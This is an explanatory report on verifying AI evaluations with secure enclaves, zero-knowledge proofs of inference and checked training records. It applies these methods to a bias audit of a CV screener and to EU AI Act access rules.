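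On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real confidential material (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

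*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details but no test scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini's safety. The hardest part was assuring each side that the other's code would not copy its secrets out of the enclave, because the code itself may contain trade secrets. The paper proposes letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

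Google's code did not fully meet this condition because it used proprietary functions that the team found too difficult to replace. AVERI therefore could not check all of the code, but it accepted the setup. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the user. In the pilot, the cloud company, Google, also owned the model under test, so the pilot is more convincing as a safeguard against accidents than against fraud. The arrangement should still keep test questions from accidentally entering Google's training data, which was one of its main purposes. A regulator that suspected a company of cheating would do better to rent the enclave from a different cloud company and verify the attestation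 itself.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* argued that such methods would need to become much more efficient before they worked for the most advanced models. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. However, their pilot used a single graphics processor, and models with trillions of parameters would need a cluster of connected enclaves. The US standards institute NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

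### Proving an answer with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The model company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, it can compute a proof that the committed weights produced that output from the given input. A customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

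Such proofs take far more computing power than the answers themselves, but they have improved quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to produce one proof about a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Song. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg's Sable, described in *Sable* (2026), and Song's FlashProve-Next appeared the same month.

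| System | Model size | Proving speed | Are the weights hidden? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per proof | Yes | Slow |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 | Yes | Checks one generated token per proof by default |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No | Suitable only for open models |
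| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion for a fully checked answer | 450 seconds of graphics processor time | By design, but the mathematical proof is unfinished | Checks only samples of the calculation |

In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Song gives a similar figure for the ratio of proving time to the time the model needs to read its input. Few companies would accept this overhead for every answer, but it is affordable for a single audit. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proofs for the 40-million-token bias test would cost about $625. They would take ten days on one graphics processor.

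By default, FlashProve checks a single token, which would be a serious limitation for a chatbot. It might be enough for a CV screener if the model's answer is a number that fits into one token. But Solberg reports that FlashProve handles inputs of 1,024 tokens, about half the length of the CV requests in this example.

A more basic problem is that the proofs may be about a slightly different model from the one the company runs. FlashProve and Sable work with whole numbers, while companies normally run their models with decimal arithmetic whose rounding can vary between machines. The systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove the converted model's answers. On one set of texts, Sable's converted model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve, Solberg reports that the two models disagreed at 6.8% of positions on one set and 9.4% on another.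 The proof would cover the scores that applicants receive only if the model company served the converted model to its customers.

Song's system instead checks samples of the original calculation and allows for rounding. By default, it tolerates errors in just under half of the calculation and breaches of the sampling rule in just under half of the generated tokens. This would catch a company that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, but a company that altered a third of the tokens could pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would make the proof require about 6.6 times the resources.

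Proofs can also cover a bias figure directly. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a test on 32,768 US mortgage applications in which a lender could prove the difference in outcomes between groups without revealing its model or the applications. Each of the test's 32 parts took under four seconds to prove, and the result was within 0.0029 of the true figure. The paper also proposes a way to draw the applications at random so that the lender cannot pick favourable ones, but this is only a design. Without it, a lender could select the applications that give a good result, which one New York auditor described as very easy.

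### Checking a training record against saved checkpoints

To show what data a model learned from, which enclaves and proofs of answers do not reveal, a company can keep a training record. The record contains the data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the following checkpoint.

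Repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, so the verifier checks only some stretches. In the scheme from *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the company records hashes of its data before the verifier chooses the stretches, so it cannot prepare honest data for only those parts. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes another rule, checking the stretches where the weights changed most, and notes that no method had a formal security guarantee at the time.

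*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines several checks. The verifier repeats suspicious stretches and some random ones, and tests whether each checkpoint's errors fit the claimed order of the data. According to the paper, this catches every attack then known from research on such records. Some false records could still pass:

- **A few false stretches:** If 5 of 1,000 stretches are false and the verifier checks 30 at random, it has an 86% chance of missing all five.
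- **Small additions:** Repeated training rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the verifier must accept small differences. A few hundred undisclosed CVs among millions of documents might fit within this margin.
- **Earlier training:** The record could begin with weights that the company had already trained on other data. The verifier needs to confirm that the first weights were random.
- **Misleading descriptions:** A correct record can prove that the company used a certain text, but not where the text came from or whether the company had the right to use it.

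The verifier also needs the data and the checkpoints, which the company will want to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs could hide them, but only for very small samples of a large model's training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token sample, for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. At 130.6 seconds per sample, a single machine would need about 8,000 years to generate proofs for a trillion tokens.

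Proofs of fine-tuning are more practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving a training step of 2,048 tokens takes 16.8 seconds when the step changes only a small set of added weights. At that rate, a proof covering the bank's 900 million tokens of past applications would take about 85 days on one machine. The bank could prove which applications it had used for fine-tuning, even though nobody could prove what data the underlying model was trained on.

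Sometimes an auditor only needs an answer about the data. In a trial by the research group EleutherAI and OpenMined, outsiders used PySyft to query a non-public training dataset without receiving a copy. An authority could use the same method to find out how many CVs a dataset contains and how many have career gaps. It would still need a training record to confirm that the company trained the model on that dataset.

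### Two questions about the CV screener

Suppose the national authority has 1,000 pairs of CVs, each pair differing only in a career gap. It wants to know whether the screener's bias score is genuine and whether the same screener scores the employer's applicants.

For the bias score, the model company loads its model into an enclave and the authority loads the CVs. The software firm must also load its instructions and the code that extracts the score, because these can change the result as much as the model can. The enclave calculates that a career gap lowers the score by 20 points on average, and signs this result together with the hashes of everything it used. If the authority trusts the enclave, it knows that no one altered the scores or left out unfavourable pairs.

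The companies could still run the test on several versions and submit only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite research on an AI company that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking and published the highest scorer. A log of every test would expose this.

To prove that the employer gets the audited screener, the companies would have to run the everyday service in enclaves too. Every score would carry a signature with the hashes from the audit. If the model company replaced its model in May, the hash would change that day, and the software firm could notice without statistical tests. The applicant who received 41 points in March could show which version had scored her.

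The authority could instead use cryptographic proofs for a sample of scores if the model is open, or if it is closed but its provider serves a version that supports them. The company would first commit to all its answers, and the authority would then choose 100 at random. If another model had produced 5% of the answers, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. At 1%, the chance would be 63%. Song similarly suggests proving about 1% of answers, which would roughly double the provider's computing costs.

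| What the authority wants to know | Evidence that could answer it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bias score genuine? | An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof | Whether the companies hid other test runs |
| Does the employer get the same screener? | Signed scores, or proofs for a random sample | Scores outside the enclave or the sample |
| Did the training data cause the bias? | A query of the data and a checked training record, in part | Small false entries, and how the data affected the scores |
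| Was the test well chosen? | None of these methods | Whether the CVs resemble real applications |
| Do recruiters rely on the scores? | None of these methods | The employer's own practice |

A poorly chosen test can make correct evidence misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack in which a model passed a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy but scored under 30% on new data of the same kind. The attack worked because the provider knew the test data beforehand and could choose its training data to match. Six of the nine published audit schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable. The remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws new test data.

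A secret test can still be irrelevant. If the authority's CVs all come from office workers, the result is weak evidence about nurses, however well the enclave protected the CVs. In the scheme by Schnabl and colleagues, the regulator agrees to the test in advance, so someone who knows about hiring could at least object to it.

### What the authority still has to trust

An enclave shifts some of the authority's trust from the model company to the chip manufacturer. If a manufacturer's secret keys leaked, an attacker could sign false attestations. Some of the chip's basic software is also closed, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on enclaves, including one that gives the processor false information about where data is in memory. The attestation lists software versions, so a verifier can reject those with known flaws, but not those with flaws that nobody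 has reported.

The authority could make a false result less likely by repeating the test in enclaves on chips from two manufacturers. But breaking either enclave would be enough to leak the secrets, so the model company may prefer to use only one.

Zero-knowledge proofs depend on complicated software, though not on the chip. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's main security properties, but according to Solberg, they only tested the programs that carry out the protocol.

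With either method, the authority also has to trust the company's description of its model, because a hash or commitment identifies a set of weights but does not show whether they are what the company advertises. Song describes an attack in which a nominally large model contains mostly meaningless weights and needs very little computing power. This matters less for a bias test than for a customer paying for a powerful model, because the test measures how the model treats CVs, whatever its size.

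### Whether EU rules would accept or require this evidence

The access rules in the European Commission's implementing regulation do not mention enclaves or cryptographic proofs, but they are broad enough for the Commission to require a provider to load its model into an enclave. This could settle much of the dispute over logging, because the provider could not read the test questions and the weights would stay encrypted.

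A provider could not insist on an enclave as the only form of access if this would materially impede the evaluation. An enclave that releases only an overall score would materially impede it if the evaluators needed to read individual answers or change the model's internal values. The evaluators could write a test program that releases more detail, but the provider would probably want to review it first.

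National authorities could accept an attested bias score as evidence about a high-risk system, but it would not replace the documentation and data that Article 74 lets them access in full. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise presents zero-knowledge proofs as evidence that auditors can add to a compliance assessment. Where an authority's right to data is disputed, as with the model company's training corpus, a query inside an enclave could be a useful compromise.

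The Act does not expressly require a model company to sign every answer it sends to a customer, but the software firm could ask for this in its written agreement under Article 25(4). Using an H100 enclave would reduce speed only modestly, so the model company could not easily refuse because of the overhead. It might still object that signed answers would reveal every change to its model, which is the information the software firm needs.
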